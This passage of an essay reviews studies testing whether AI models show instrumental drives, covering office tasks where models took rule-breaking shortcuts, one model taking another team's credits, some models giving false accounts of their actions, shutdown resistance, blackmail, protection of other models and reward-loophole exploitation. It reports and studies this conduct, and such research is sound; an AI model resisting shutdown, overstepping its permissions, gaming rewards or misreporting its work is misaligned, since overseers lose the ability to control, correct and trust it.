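The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, but each had only 168 runs, so the true rate for either could still be as high as about 2%. Both companies have since released more capable models. When the official procedure could work, the ten models completed the task 98.9% of the time, nearly always by following it.

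Comparing versions of the tasks helps to explain why models take shortcuts. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that models could finish the task only by taking the shortcut, the share of runs with a shortcut rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. In two other versions the rules allowed the shortcut, and models took it 7.6 percentage points more often when it was useful than when it was useless. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. If models were imitating dramatic stories, we would expect more misbehaviour when the stakes sound higher, so these results favour the view that models either reason from the task or have learned a habit of finishing it.

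In most of the cases the researchers confirmed by reading the records, the model tried the official procedure first. When one budget task left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The researchers saw no sign of coherent planning against users, though a few models gave false accounts of what they had done.

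These tasks were short and had no real users, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The researchers found 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned recognizing a test, and it took the shortcut in only one. Shortcut rates also differed widely between companies' models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can both plan well enough to do office work, so planning ability alone doesn't determine how often a model takes such shortcuts.

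### What reinforcement learning changes

Training is now central to Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their claim that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want". If that is right, the more successes developers reward, the more models should pursue instrumental goals.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether this happens by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training, which they could do because its developers had released copies from many stages. In the last phase of training, the model was rewarded for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The researchers gave 16 of the released copies the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour, and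 another model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on which answers people or models prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate began to rise before reinforcement learning started, but ended at less than half its original level. Compared with the first copy, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers to 13 prompts and started giving them to three. If training had no effect, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues found that prompts with harmful wording didn't explain the decline. A larger version of the model showed a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

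The exact rates are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. Each answer also had a length limit. If the later copies reasoned for longer, it may have cut off more of their answers before they reached anything a judge would count. Still, these figures don't support the idea that rewarding success always strengthens the drives.

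Rewards can make behaviour worse when they favour the wrong thing. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its score in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to exploit the opponent. After the training, the model behaved more selfishly than before in other tests, including one about sharing money. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, which models often learned to exploit for reward without being told to.

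In these two studies the models learned the behaviour that was rewarded, and in the first they carried what they had learned into other situations. That is dangerous, but the danger depends on how developers set up the training. We can learn little about it from Omohundro's argument, because he derived the drives from the usefulness of resources and survival, whatever the goal.

### Goals or noise

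Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become steadily more consistent. If he was right, the mistakes of more capable models should look increasingly like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models each question at least 30 times. They divided the errors into bias, the part that stays the same each time, and variance, the part that changes. If a model has the wrong goal, its errors should be mostly bias.

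They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

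Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they measure the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise just because bias falls. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model's answers average 12 with a variance of 1. Its average squared error is 5, with 4 from bias and 1 from variance, so variance makes up 20%. If a better model's answers average 10.5 with the same variance, its error is 1.25, and variance makes up 80%. By this measure the better model is messier, although its answers vary no more and are much more accurate.

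We also can't learn much from wrong answers to science questions about what a model would do if someone tried to switch it off. A planner might try a different way of staying on each time with the same aim. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at the same question made errors more consistent, though combining attempts may be impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. Their results count against the prediction that greater ability automatically brings coherence, but they don't rule out coherent goals in particular situations.

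### Following instructions and accepting correction

The shutdown and office experiments already contain much evidence that models do as people ask. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a further test of the Gemini models on office tasks with the official procedure blocked, and the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the rules cut this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

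Training contributes to this obedience. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3 with and without training to follow instructions. In the trained versions, a short sentence discouraging instrumental behaviour reduced it to a few per cent of answers, partly because the models more often refused to answer. The sentence worked less well on the versions without this training. But the trained models also followed a sentence encouraging the behaviour. In the larger trained model, the rates under the two sentences differed by 79 percentage points, compared with 35 in its counterpart without the training.

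Researchers can also change the preferences themselves. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, even in situations it wasn't trained on. Larger models had expressed more dislike of such changes, which is not the same as preventing them.

Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and attribute this to the company releasing models, noticing problems and correcting them. This is strong evidence that developers can correct the systems they have now, but weaker evidence about systems that could prevent the correction. The commenter on the shutdown study also doubted that developers could keep adding an instruction for every harmful action that might help with a task, especially once they train models on much longer tasks.

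### Partial credit for a right prediction

Omohundro predicted that machines would resist being switched off, and in some experiments they have. How far we should trust the rest of his argument depends on why they resisted. If someone predicts that a bridge will close because of rust, and a flood closes it instead, they deserve only part of the credit. They were right that the bridge would close, but we shouldn't trust them more about rust on other bridges.

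If models resist being stopped because they reason from a goal, the tendency should carry over to any planner that can notice a chance to resist, and better planners will notice more chances. If they resist out of a habit of finishing tasks, the tendency depends on what developers reward, and developers could reward stopping on request. If models are imitating people, the tendency should be strongest in systems that learn from human writing, and a machine that had never seen any might not have it. Resistance that comes from imitation therefore gives almost no support to an argument meant to hold for any design, even when it matches the argument's prediction exactly.

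By this standard, the shutdown and office experiments earn Omohundro the most credit, because the behaviour increased when it was useful for the task. The blackmail and the protection of other models earn him less. It would help to train two models on the same long tasks, with all stories about survival removed from one model's training text, and see whether both avoid their off switches.

How strongly resistance in an experiment supports the claim depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose the observer's 30% credence is in the claim that goals alone will produce the drives in systems that learn from people, and that resistance had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true. If other causes were unlikely, so that resistance had only a 10% chance if the claim is false, seeing it would raise the observer's credence to 77%. But rewards and imitation could also cause resistance.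 If they raise that 10% chance to 50%, the credence rises only to 41%.

The observer must also count that clear instructions nearly always stopped the resistance. If that result had a 50% chance when the claim is true and an 80% chance when it is false, the credence falls back to 30%. Other people would choose different numbers, and someone who thinks Omohundro's exception for counteracted drives covers the instructions would lower their credence less.
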